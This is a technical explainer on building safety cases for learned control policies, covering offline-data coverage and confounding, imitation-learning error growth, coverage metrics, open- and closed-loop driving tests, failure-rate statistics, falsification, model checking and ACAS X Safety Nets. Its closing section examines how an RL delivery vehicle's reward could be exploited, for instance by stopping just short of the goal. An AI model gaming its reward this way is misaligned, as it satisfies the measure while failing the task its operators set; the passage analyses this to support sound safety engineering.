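Some quantities, such as cargo weight, will remain uncertain. The engineers can vary them over their plausible range and show that the policy meets its requirements throughout. Other people's behaviour is harder to deal with, because a ferry captain reacts to what the ship does and no sea trial covers every captain.

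All this evidence applies to one version of the simulator. The club therefore expects developers to protect the training environment from accidental or unauthorised changes, just as they would protect a dataset.

### Learning from records of other people's decisions

A policy that learns from stored records depends on the choices of whoever was in charge at the time. Let $\mu(a \mid s)$ be the probability that those people took action $a$ in state $s$. The overlap condition is that, in every state $s$ that the policy $\pi$ reaches,

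$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu(a \mid s) > 0$$

The records must contain every action that the policy would take in each state it reaches. In practice, they must contain enough examples of each action in each state, because a reviewer can learn very little from one patient who recovered after an unusual dose.

Good medical practice makes it hard for the records to cover what a policy would do. If competent doctors never give a certain dose to patients with weak hearts, the records contain no evidence that the dose is dangerous. The policy may also take patients into states that the doctors avoided. Even if the doctors agree with the policy half the time, only about one record in 1,024 will match it for ten decisions in a row.

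*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of mathematical guarantees, advises practitioners to estimate coverage before they trust a policy trained on stored data, and to collect more diverse data if coverage is poor. A hospital can't vary its treatments just to fill gaps in a dataset. It can restrict the policy to actions that doctors took often in similar states, but this rules out some treatments that might have been better. Someone also has to decide what counts as "similar", because two patients rarely have identical readings and doses.

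Records can satisfy the overlap condition and still mislead because the people who made the decisions may have known something that the records leave out, a problem called hidden confounding. In an invented example, 200 patients have identical recorded states. The doctors could see that half of them looked very ill, but nobody wrote it down.

| | High dose | Low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Looked very ill | 40 of 80 died (50%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) |
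| Looked less ill | 2 of 20 died (10%) | 16 of 80 died (20%) |
| All patients, as recorded | 42 of 100 died (42%) | 28 of 100 died (28%) |

The high dose cut the death rate by ten percentage points, both in patients who looked very ill and in those who did not. But doctors gave it mostly to the first group, so in the records it appears to raise the death rate. A policy trained on those records would learn to avoid it. A million more records of the same kind would only make the wrong answer look more certain. Off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's performance from such records, could be wrong for the same reason.

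The evidence against confounding has to come largely from outside the dataset. Engineers can ask doctors what information they use to choose a dose and then add that information to the records, or compare the policy's conclusions with those of randomised trials. They can also calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to reverse a conclusion, and ask doctors whether a factor that strong is plausible. The problem doesn't arise when a policy learns from its own actions in a simulator, because those actions aren't chosen by someone who knows more than the policy does.

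### How errors build up when a policy copies an expert

In imitation learning, the expert's records may be accurate and plentiful but still cover too few states. In the worst case, the policy errs at every step after its first mistake, so the total error can grow with the square of the length of the run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probabilities that lead to this growth.

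If a policy's inputs didn't depend on its earlier actions, its expected number of errors over $T$ steps would be $eT$, where $e$ is its error rate per step in states that the expert visits.

The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, because the policy must get $t-1$ steps right and then one wrong. It spoils $T-t+1$ steps, including its own, so the expected number of spoiled steps is

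$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} e(1-e)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\approx\; \frac{eT^2}{2} \quad \text{when } eT \text{ is small}$$

With $e = 0.001$, this gives:

| Steps in the run | Expected errors if inputs are independent | Expected spoiled steps in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

In a run of 500 steps, the policy has a 39% chance of making at least one error, and a run with an error loses 271 steps on average. The average loss over all runs is therefore about 110 steps, well below the general bound of $eT^2$, which is 250.

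A policy can do badly even if it can recover from its errors. Ross and colleagues cite a task in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. For the same $e$ and $T$, their formula gives about 92 mistakes.

The known remedy is to collect corrections on the learner's own trajectories, as DAgger does. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. Ross and colleagues show that the extra loss is then at most $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches. The factor $u$ is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound for a 500-step run is 2.5 if the expert can always limit the damage to 5 steps. If one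 mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ is about 500 and the bound is 250 again.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can prevent worst-case error from growing quadratically with the length of the task, even if the learner can consult the expert during its own runs. So a safety case that relies on corrections also has to show that recovery is possible. A ship 50 metres off course in open water can steer back, but one that has entered a channel too narrow to turn in may not be able to.

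Collecting the corrections also means letting an imperfect policy act, either in a simulator or with an expert ready to step in. Ross and colleagues let the expert keep control part of the time in early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and visit states that later ones will not. For the same reason, corrections from the early rounds provide little evidence about the policy that is finally deployed.

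### Measuring coverage of the operating domain

For RL, the Safety Critical Systems Club suggests measuring coverage by counting the state-action pairs that the developers have tried. Where the outcome is partly random, they may need to try each pair several times. This measure works for a board game with a few thousand positions. But the delivery vehicle has 48 sensor readings. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 280 trillion combinations, though many could never occur.

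*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a more practical method and applies it to two neural networks that help aircraft avoid each other, one by advising turns and the other by advising climbs or descents. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their data are both representative (following the distribution the developers specified for the operating domain) and complete (containing the required combinations of conditions).

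The method tests representativeness one parameter at a time. Engineers choose a target distribution for the parameter, preferably from real flights, or otherwise from a trusted simulation, a physical argument or expert judgement. They divide the parameter's range into bins, typically 100, and check that every bin contains at least one data point. Then they measure how much the distribution of the data differs from the target.

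They first tried the chi-squared test, which EASA names as a possible method. It compares the observed count $O_i$ in each bin with the count $E_i$ that the target predicts:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

But $\chi^2$ grows with the amount of data. Suppose ten bins should each hold 10% of the data, but one holds 10.1% and another 9.9%. With 10,000 data points, $\chi^2$ is 0.2 and the data pass easily. With 1.97 million, the number of rows Stefani and colleagues had for each network, it is about 39, well above the usual cut-off of 17. In their study, the test rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly, so they dropped the test.

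They replaced it with two measures of the size of the mismatch. Cramér's V is $\sqrt{\chi^2/n}$, where $n$ is the number of data points, so it doesn't grow just because there are more data. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is especially sensitive to places where the target predicts data but there are hardly any. Both are zero for a perfect match. A parameter passes if all its bins contain data and both measures are low enough.

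Four of the eight parameters passed. These are some of the results:

| Parameter | Bins with data | KL divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (climb/descend network) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Distance to other aircraft (turn network) | 100% | 0.024, excellent | 0.021, excellent |
| Difference in altitude (climb/descend network) | 90% | 1.04, fail | 0.17, good |
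| Own rate of climb (climb/descend network) | 64% | 1.55, fail | 0.24, moderate |

The reported values of V look too small. By the paper's formula, a V of 0.0013 with at most 1.97 million rows means $\chi^2$ is no more than about 3.3, which the test would have accepted. The figures make sense if the calculation also divided $\chi^2$ by the degrees of freedom (99 for 100 bins), as the paper's discussion suggests. Without that division, these values of V would be about ten times larger. The time to closest approach would still be excellent, but the distance to the other aircraft would be only moderate and would no longer pass. Altitude would fail on both measures, so the two would no longer appear to disagree.

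The altitude result also shows that whether data counts as sufficient depends heavily on the target distribution. The simulated encounters were mostly within 500 feet of altitude, while the target was a broad bell curve across 2,800 feet either way. Stefani and colleagues accept that the failure is partly due to an unrealistic target, which they chose by expert judgement.

Checking data coverage one parameter at a time can miss combinations. A hundred data points can fill all 100 bins for altitude and all 100 for rate of climb, yet cover only 100 of the 10,000 pairs. EASA expects coverage of pairs, which can still miss dangers that need three conditions at once. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) deals with completeness of coverage.

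### Does covering the starting conditions cover the trajectories?

The collision-avoidance data come from simulated trajectories. Each simulation began about 55 seconds before the closest approach, and at about 30 seconds the aircraft automatically followed the network's advice. The distribution of climb rates therefore depends partly on the network. A retrained network that advised steeper climbs would produce different data from the same starting conditions, so the engineers would have to measure coverage again.

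The time to closest approach has the best score but is the least informative parameter. If a simulator records data at regular intervals as this time runs down, the recorded times will be evenly distributed whatever the aircraft do. For simplicity, Stefani and colleagues also leave the network's previous advice out of the operating domain, although it is the network input that most directly reflects earlier decisions.

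The number of rows is also misleading. Consecutive rows from one encounter are nearly identical, so 1.97 million rows might represent many thousands of encounters or far fewer. Cramér's V would be the same in either case. A reviewer would also want to know how many separate encounters there were and how varied they were.

Data that cover the starting conditions are sufficient only if each start leads to one trajectory and nearby starts lead to similar trajectories. With wind and other traffic, the same start can lead to different trajectories. Even without them, a policy can turn nearby starts into very different trajectories, for example if a difference of a few metres determines whether a ship passes ahead of a ferry or behind it.

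Trials with random starting positions can miss a weakness. Imrie and colleagues' vehicle met its requirements in 500 such trials, but in 250 trials that began close to the obstacle, it reached its destination too rarely and spent too long in unsafe zones. A vehicle can also get close to an obstacle mid-journey, so engineers need to know how it behaves there however it got there.

An alternative is to cover all the states in the operating domain, wherever they occur in a trajectory. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) proves that this can work for a policy that controls the heating and cooling of a building with eight zones. The theorem has three main conditions:

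- Every state in the operating region is close to one in the dataset.
- Small changes in the state, the action or outside influences have only limited effects on the next temperatures.
- From every state in the dataset, the next temperatures are inside the permitted range by a margin $r$, which is large enough to allow for the gaps between data points.

If the permitted range is 18 to 24°C and $r$ is 0.5°C, every recorded next temperature must be between 18.5 and 23.5°C. Any state missing from the data then also leads to permitted temperatures. Since every permitted state leads to another permitted state, the building's temperature stays in the range however long the policy runs.

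This approach requires a lot of data. Dividing that 6-degree range into half-degree steps for eight zones gives 12⁸, or about 430 million, combinations, before counting anything else in the state. The recorded next states also come from the policy, so the developers have to generate them again after retraining. The second condition is much easier to justify for room temperatures, which change gradually, than for a ship that might suddenly switch from passing ahead of a ferry to passing behind it.

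## How can a policy's behaviour be verified?

Verifiers can test a stop-sign detector on labelled images that its developers have never seen. The nearest equivalent for a driving policy is an open-loop test, which compares the policy's actions with the recorded actions of a human driver. The policy's actions do not change what happens next in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls a real or simulated car, so its actions determine the states it meets next. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) restricts open-loop tests to imitation learning. Reinforcement learning does not train a policy to match a human driver, so a mismatch would mean little.

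### A planner that does well in one test and badly in the other

UniAD is a neural network that plans a car's path from camera images. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for UniAD and six similar planners. A planner's open-loop error is the average distance between the path it planned and the one the human driver took. Its closed-loop success is the share of simulated routes it completed without an infraction, such as hitting a pedestrian or running a red light.

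| Planner | Open-loop error (metres) | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 9.5% |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 30.7% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 10.0% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 48.2% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 28.1% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 30.7% |
| TCP | 1.70 | 7.7% |

UniAD stayed closest to the human driver's path but failed on nine routes out of ten. Hydra-NeXt strayed further from that path and succeeded five times as often. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the open-loop error and a closed-loop driving score. The seven published pairs of values give about −0.14, an even weaker correlation.

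*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces such disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop results to several causes. An open-loop test only samples states that the human driver reached, and it often penalises a path that differs from the human's but is just as good. Other road users in the test don't react to the policy, and the scores typically ignore traffic violations. Closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering, and these may not affect an open-loop test.

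A policy can score well in an open-loop test without sensing the road. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) describes a small network whose only input was the car's own motion. On a widely used set of recordings, the network matched the best planners on distance from the human driver's path and on predicted collisions.

Open-loop tests can still identify very poor policies. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more complex scenarios, a simple network of this kind had an average open-loop error of 8.36 metres, compared with about 1 metre for three full planners, and succeeded on only 1% of closed-loop runs. But open-loop error was less useful for choosing among the better planners. VAD had a smaller error than UniAD (0.89 metres against 1.08), yet UniAD drove best, with a success rate of 47%.

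Newer open-loop scores measure whether a planned four-second path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Wang and colleagues found that one such score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores across eight planners. However, the closed-loop score reflects more than safety, because it also rewards completing the route and penalises slow driving. Its correlation was 0.83 with the progress part of the open-loop score but only 0.45 with the collision part. The planner with the best open-loop collision score came fifth in the closed-loop ranking, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its cautious driving. A safety case therefore needs the number of collisions in closed-loop tests, not just an overall driving score.

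Closed-loop tests can mislead too. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) examined Bench2Drive, the benchmark behind UniAD's closed-loop results in the table. The benchmark's controller is supposed to follow the planned path, but it sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead, and in some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. Without this help, UniAD's completed routes fell from 3 of 10 to none, and its driving score fell from 53 to 20. VAD completed 3 routes either way. A dummy policy that ignored its sensors, drove at 5 metres per second and steered towards the next route point completed 2.

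With only ten routes, the difference between 3 and 0 could be chance, but the drop in the driving score is harder to dismiss. If the real car will have the same controller, verifiers should test the policy with it and make their claim about the combination. If the car will not have that controller, including it in the test credits the policy with steering that the controller did.

### How many clean runs are enough?

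Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ in each closed-loop run, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To claim at most one collision in 10,000 encounters, verifiers need about 30,000 clean runs. Each collision they see raises the number:

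| Collisions seen | Runs needed to claim at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 78,000 |

Testers have to choose a row of the table before they start. If they plan 30,000 runs but would extend the test to 47,000 after seeing one collision, a policy with a true collision rate of one in 10,000 encounters has a 7.6% chance of passing, because it gets a second try.

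A policy that never leaves the harbour would pass a test that counts only collisions. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) prevent this by counting a run as a failure if the policy either misses its goal or exceeds a safety limit. A safety case also needs a separate figure for collisions, since a collision is worse than a late arrival. GS and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure rate with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for any number of runs and failures and reduces to the rule of three when there are no failures. They accept a policy only if this upper bound, and not just the observed failure rate, is within the limit.

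*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that the test is demanding. If the limit is 5%, a policy with a true failure rate of 3–4% will usually not pass. In a test of 200 runs, for example, the upper bound is below 5% only if there are at most 4 failures, and showing that the true rate is above 5% takes at least 16. A result of 5 to 15 failures is inconclusive.

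The rule of three also relies on several assumptions, and the safety case has to defend each of them.

Runs must be independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each run and draw a new starting state and new noise. Verifiers could not treat 3,000 voyages with ten encounters each as 30,000 independent runs, because encounters on the same voyage share cargo and weather. If the ten encounters on a voyage always had the same outcome, there would be only 3,000 independent results, and the bound would be 1 in 1,000.

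All the test runs must use the same policy, because a bound for one trained policy doesn't carry over to the next. If the developers retrain after a collision, they must restart the count of test runs from zero. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, every statement about a learning method rests on three training runs, however many times the testers sample each resulting policy.

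Each kind of scenario must be as common in the tests as in operation. Suppose a ship's policy never collides in clear weather but collides in 1 in 200 encounters in dense fog, and 5% of real encounters happen in dense fog, so the real collision rate is 1 in 4,000 encounters. If only 0.1% of the test runs have dense fog, 30,000 runs include about 30 in fog, and there is an 86% chance that none of them ends in a collision. The verifiers would then wrongly claim a collision rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

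The simulator must also be right about collisions. Suppose that in 1 in 1,000 encounters the simulated ship passes safely but the real one would hit something. After 30,000 clean runs, the bound on the real collision rate is about 11 in 10,000. Even a billion more runs would only lower the bound to 10 in 10,000, so beyond a certain point the money is better spent on sea trials that check the simulator.

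GS and colleagues add noise to the policy's observations and actions, and repeat the test at many noise levels to map where the policy is reliable. The map helps in choosing the operating domain, but testing at more levels gives the verifiers more chances to be wrong. With a separate 95% bound for each of 100 noise levels, as many as five bounds on average could be too low. To be 95% confident in all 100 at once, the verifiers could use 99.95% confidence for each, which raises each bound from $3/n$ to about $7.6/n$.

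### Searching for failures

Random testing is slow at finding faults. If a policy collides once in 10,000 encounters, verifiers need 10,000 runs on average to see one collision, and most of the runs are uneventful. Falsification is a search for a scenario in which the policy breaks a requirement. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* describes it as the work of an adversary that controls the disturbances in the environment. For a ship, it might go like this:

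1. The verifiers list what can vary, such as the wind at each moment and when and how sharply a ferry turns. One complete set of these values is a disturbance trajectory.
2. They run the policy and record how close it came to breaking the requirement, for example the smallest distance to the ferry.
3. An optimisation algorithm changes the disturbances in a way that it predicts will make the distance smaller, and the verifiers run the policy again.
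4. They repeat this until the ships collide or they run out of time.

The search is efficient because it uses near misses to choose the next test. Suppose the ship passes 300 metres from the ferry, then 180 metres when the ferry turns ten seconds later, then 70 metres when the ferry turns later still. Random testing would record three successes and ignore the shrinking distance when choosing the next run. The search would try even later turns, and may find a collision within a few more runs. It can fail if the distance gives no warning, for instance if the policy is safe until one particular combination of inputs makes it turn the wrong way.

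If the search finds no collisions in 30,000 runs, the rule of three doesn't apply. The algorithm chose each run based on earlier ones, so the runs aren't independent, and they don't reflect how often each scenario happens at sea. The algorithm may have spent 29,000 runs exploring late turns when the policy's real weakness was handling a ferry that reverses. Verifiers also can't estimate a failure rate from a search that does find collisions. If 50 out of 100 runs end in a collision, the search might have found the same rare scenario 50 times.

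*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes three tasks: falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. It describes the third as important for certification. Estimating this probability requires a model of how likely each disturbance is. Some methods attempt all three tasks. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues repeatedly fit a statistical model that predicts where failures lie, and use it both to choose the next tests and to estimate the failure probability.

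The simplest way to estimate a real-world collision rate from tests that concentrate on dangerous scenarios is to weight each result by how common its scenario is in operation. Suppose verifiers want to show that a ship's policy causes a collision in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, and 0.5% of real encounters happen in fog. They run 5,000 encounters in fog and 5,000 in clear weather, and see 50 collisions in fog and none in clear weather. The weighted estimate is 0.5% × 1%, or 1 in 20,000. But 5,000 clear-weather encounters without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 6 in 10,000 in those conditions, where 99.5% of real encounters happen, so the tests don't show that the overall rate is below 1 in 10,000.

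### Edge cases that language models write

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) uses two language models to search for edge cases. The paper tests an RL policy that steers a simulated robot round a circular room, where it must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, then writes layouts of tiles and obstacles. The other criticises each layout, and the first revises it.

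The robot then attempts each layout 50 times in the simulator. If it succeeds in 45 attempts or fewer, has more than 24 collisions, or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, the model writes a layout that differs from those on a list of recent ones. Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these layouts with two sets of 512 random ones, one with 1–10 obstacles and the other with 5–10.

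The robot succeeded less often and had more collisions in the language models' layouts than in the random ones. In one, it collided 89 times over 50 attempts and ran out of time in 15 of them. Several of the worst layouts had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point, so the developers know what to fix. The random layouts covered the room more evenly, and one of them also produced a very bad result by chance. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

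It is harder to tell how much the language models' placement of obstacles contributed to the failures. The models generally chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most the rules allowed, while the random layouts had anywhere from 1 to 20 tiles. More obstacles and a longer task would cause more failures wherever the obstacles were. Random layouts that all had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the language models' layouts also broke the rules by having more than 10 obstacles, so failures there may lie outside the operating domain. In addition, the obstacles in the training data were all of size 1, while those in the tests could be up to three times as large.

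Hodge and colleagues draw the safety argument in GSN. The top claim is that the robot avoids collisions with infrastructure, and the requirement behind it is zero collisions. They set out two things that the engineers must argue:

- For each requirement, they have covered the scenarios that are relevant to it.
- For the requirements as a whole, they have covered the operating domain, including unsafe scenarios that nobody knew about.

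The evidence consists of the test scores, a log of failures and collisions, the newly discovered edge cases and a report that links each type of layout to the weakness it exposed. This evidence refutes the top claim of zero collisions, since a single collision is enough to disprove it. The developers would have to retrain the policy, restrict the operating domain or add a runtime guard, and then test again.

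The search is much weaker as evidence of coverage. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no absolute measure of coverage, since the aim is to find scenarios that are still unknown. They judge the range of layouts from the spread of the scores and by watching some of the runs. They also suggest switching between language models, which might write different kinds of layout. Verifiers could measure coverage more directly by planting faults. If they trained 20 policies with 20 known weaknesses, such as never having met an obstacle on the left, and the search found 18, they would have some basis for trusting the search when it finds nothing in the real policy. The planted faults would have to resemble the ones that training produces by accident, which is hard to show.

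### Probabilistic model checking

Tests estimate how a policy behaves by running it. In probabilistic model checking, verifiers build a simplified mathematical model of the policy and its environment, and then calculate the probability that the model meets a requirement. There are three steps:

1. Group the possible states into a manageable number of abstract ones.
2. Run the policy many times and count how often it moves from each abstract state to each of the others.
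3. Write the requirement as a formula and have a program calculate its probability.

Suppose a delivery vehicle has just four abstract states: clear of the obstacle, near it, collided and arrived. From "clear", the vehicle arrives 80% of the time and gets near the obstacle 20% of the time. From "near", it collides 5% of the time and gets clear again 95% of the time. Let $x$ be the probability of an eventual collision from "clear" and $y$ the probability from "near". Then

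$$x = 0.2\,y, \qquad y = 0.05 + 0.95\,x$$

which gives $x \approx 1.2\%$ and $y \approx 6.2\%$. The model would meet a requirement to collide on at most 10% of missions.

Imrie and colleagues do this for their delivery vehicle with the program PRISM. Their abstract state records whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, at its destination or in a collision, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. They estimate the transition probabilities from 5,000 trials. The formulas need checking as well. As printed, the numbers for "collided" and "reached the goal" are swapped, so one formula requires the vehicle to collide on at least 60% of missions.

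Abstraction error is one of two errors the method introduces. It arises when verifiers group together states that behave differently. Imrie and colleagues' abstract state doesn't include speed or direction, so a vehicle heading for the obstacle can be in the same state as one driving away from it. If half the vehicles in a state are approaching fast and 10% of those collide, while the rest never do, the model gives every vehicle in that state a 5% chance of a collision. Imrie and colleagues say that verifiers should assess whether the model still captures the important features of the system. Verifiers could, for example, split a state by speed and see whether the result changes.

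Estimation error comes from the limited number of trials. If the vehicle was in some state 30 times and never collided from there, the model may assign that collision zero probability, although the true probability could be as high as 10%. If a policy collides once in 10,000 missions, there is a 61% chance that 5,000 trials contain no collisions. PRISM's calculation would then give a collision probability of zero.

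The model may add nothing to what the trials show about the overall collision rate. If the verifiers build it from the raw frequencies in complete trials and use the same mix of starting states, its collision rate will exactly equal the share of trials that ended in a collision. This holds however crude the abstraction is, because the number of times the vehicle entered and left each state already satisfies the model's equations. In that case, the confidence bound should come from the 5,000 trials, and the verifiers shouldn't present the two results as independent confirmation of each other.

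Model checking is more useful for questions about what happens partway through a mission, such as how likely a collision is once the vehicle is near the obstacle and short of energy. It can answer them by combining parts of many different trials, but a bad abstraction also does the most damage to these answers. Imrie and colleagues suggest that a model might reveal a policy's tendencies too, such as staying close to objects along a particular route.

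### Checking every input against a reference table

Verification is much easier when somebody has already worked out the right action for every state. ACAS X, a new system for avoiding mid-air collisions, comes close. Its designers described encounters between aircraft with a probabilistic model and used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes, to score every piece of advice in every state. The system looks up the current state and gives the pilot the advice with the highest score.

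The table is too big for current aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., August 2026) puts the original table at hundreds of gigabytes and says that even a heavily reduced version needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in a fraction of the space, but it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could send an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

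Researchers have used formal methods to prove that such networks have certain desirable properties. One tool, Reluplex, proved a set of ten for early versions. Christensen and colleagues point out that these proofs cover selected properties and not whether the network agrees with the whole table. A Safety Net deals with the whole table directly:

1. The developers train the network on every entry in the table.
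2. They run it on every one of those inputs and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Wherever the two differ, they store the input and the correct advice in a small lookup table.
4. In flight, the system checks the lookup table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems based on early prototypes of ACAS X. One, HCAS, advises turns, and the other, VCAS, advises climbs and descents.

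| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked for each network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the lookup tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks were wrong on about 7,500 inputs for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS, and the lookup tables correct all of them. The developers don't need separate test data, because there are no unseen inputs. A worse network would need a bigger lookup table, but the advice would be just as accurate. As long as the aircraft stay on the inputs in the table, the system also makes no errors that could build up over a trajectory, as they do in imitation learning.

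Real aircraft are often in states that fall between those listed in the table. The table lists the other aircraft's direction in steps of 9 degrees, and the Safety Net rounds each real state to the nearest listed one. The direction can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees, a sideways error of about 3,100 feet when the other aircraft is 40,000 feet away. The original systems blend the scores of neighbouring entries instead of rounding. A 2021 version of the Safety Net came with a proof of agreement over whole regions between the listed inputs, but only at fixed speeds and a single time to closest approach. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their own guarantee to those regions for future work.

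The two test systems are also far smaller than the real ones. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standard for the full system covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full turn system would have about 1.2 billion states for each network. At the same error rate, each network would need about 4.2 million corrections, up from fewer than 200.

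As in any comparison with an existing controller, the safety case also needs evidence that the table is safe, because a Safety Net reproduces any bad advice the table contains. Engineers can collect that evidence once and reuse it for every network they train.

Most learned policies have no such table. Dynamic programming works for ACAS X because a few variables describe an encounter, and the designers have a model of how the aircraft move. A table for Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle, with its 48 sensor readings, would be impossibly large. For sepsis treatment, even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because nobody has a reliable model of how each patient will respond to each dose. The developers of these policies use learning to find good actions, rather than to store known ones in less memory, as the developers of a Safety Net do.

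Engineers can use part of the method when a policy has only a few input variables. An insulin policy whose inputs are a patient's blood sugar, its rate of change and the amount of insulin still active might have a million possible combinations of values at the precision of its sensors. Nobody can list the best dose for each combination, but doctors can write a rule such as "give no insulin when blood sugar is low and falling", and a computer can check the policy against it for all million combinations in seconds. If the policy passes, the check proves that it never breaks the rule on those inputs.

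## Does the argument hold in a complete worked example?

Imrie and colleagues take a simulated delivery vehicle through AMLAS-RL, and it fails at the fifth of the six stages because the verification team finds that it struggles when it starts close to an obstacle. The paper recommends returning to the third stage, and describes only what would happen in the sixth stage, deployment, if a later version passed. The example therefore covers the whole method but does not produce a finished safety case. The paper also omits the completed arguments that each stage should produce, so readers have to work out what the evidence supports.

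### Three requirements

At every step the policy sets the speed of the vehicle's left and right wheels. The vehicle must reach a goal while avoiding eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one unit per step, even if it stands still. It has three safety requirements:

| | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SR1 | Reach the goal before the energy runs out, with a probability of at least 60% | The mission needs this success rate |
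| SR2 | Spend no longer than 20 steps in an unsafe zone | A HAZOP found that around 20 steps in total could put the cargo at substantial risk |
| SR3 | Collide with the obstacle on at most 10% of missions | Retrieving a damaged vehicle is risky for the people who do it |

The table's version of SR3 is an interpretation. In the paper, SR3 requires that the vehicle "will not collide" with this obstacle "on any mission with probability of 0.1". Literally, this could mean that the vehicle avoids a collision only 10% of the time. It could also mean that the chance of any collision over all the vehicle's missions is limited to 10%. In their tests, Imrie and colleagues assume a limit for each mission. The choice matters because a vehicle that collides on 5.8% of missions (the rate from their model checking) is well within a 10% limit per mission, but has an 11% chance of at least one collision in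 two missions and a 45% chance in ten.

The figures need justification too. In the stop-sign example, engineers derived them from the car's braking distance and the number of signs it would meet. Imrie and colleagues attribute the 60% to domain knowledge and don't explain why 10% is tolerable, although they call collisions catastrophic in their training plan. That is acceptable in an illustration, but in a real safety case, evidence that the vehicle meets SR3 would show little about its safety without a good reason for choosing 10%.

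### The reward and how a policy might exploit it

The developers used an algorithm called DDPG, which trains two neural networks together. The critic learns to predict the total reward that will follow from an action, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly. After correcting a sign error in the paper, the reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

- $D_t$ is the distance to the goal after step $t$.
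- $\beta$ is a scaling factor.
- $c_t$ is 10 if the vehicle hits the obstacle, 0.1 if it is in an unsafe zone, and 0 otherwise.

If we ignore the discount factor, the distance terms over a whole mission add up to $\beta$ times the overall reduction in distance. The vehicle therefore can't collect extra reward by driving back and forth, because it loses as much on the way out as it gains on the way back.

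But the formula gives no extra reward for arriving. If $\beta$ is 1 and the goal is 2 metres away, a vehicle that arrives earns 2 points before any penalties, while one that stops 5 centimetres short earns 1.95 and fails SR1. The penalty for a single step in an unsafe zone is twice the reward for those last 5 centimetres.

Imrie and colleagues used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks that includes a standard level with the same eight zones, single obstacle and 48 sensor readings. The reward in Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task uses the same distance formula but adds a bonus for reaching the goal. Imrie and colleagues' printed formula omits this bonus, but their code may include it.

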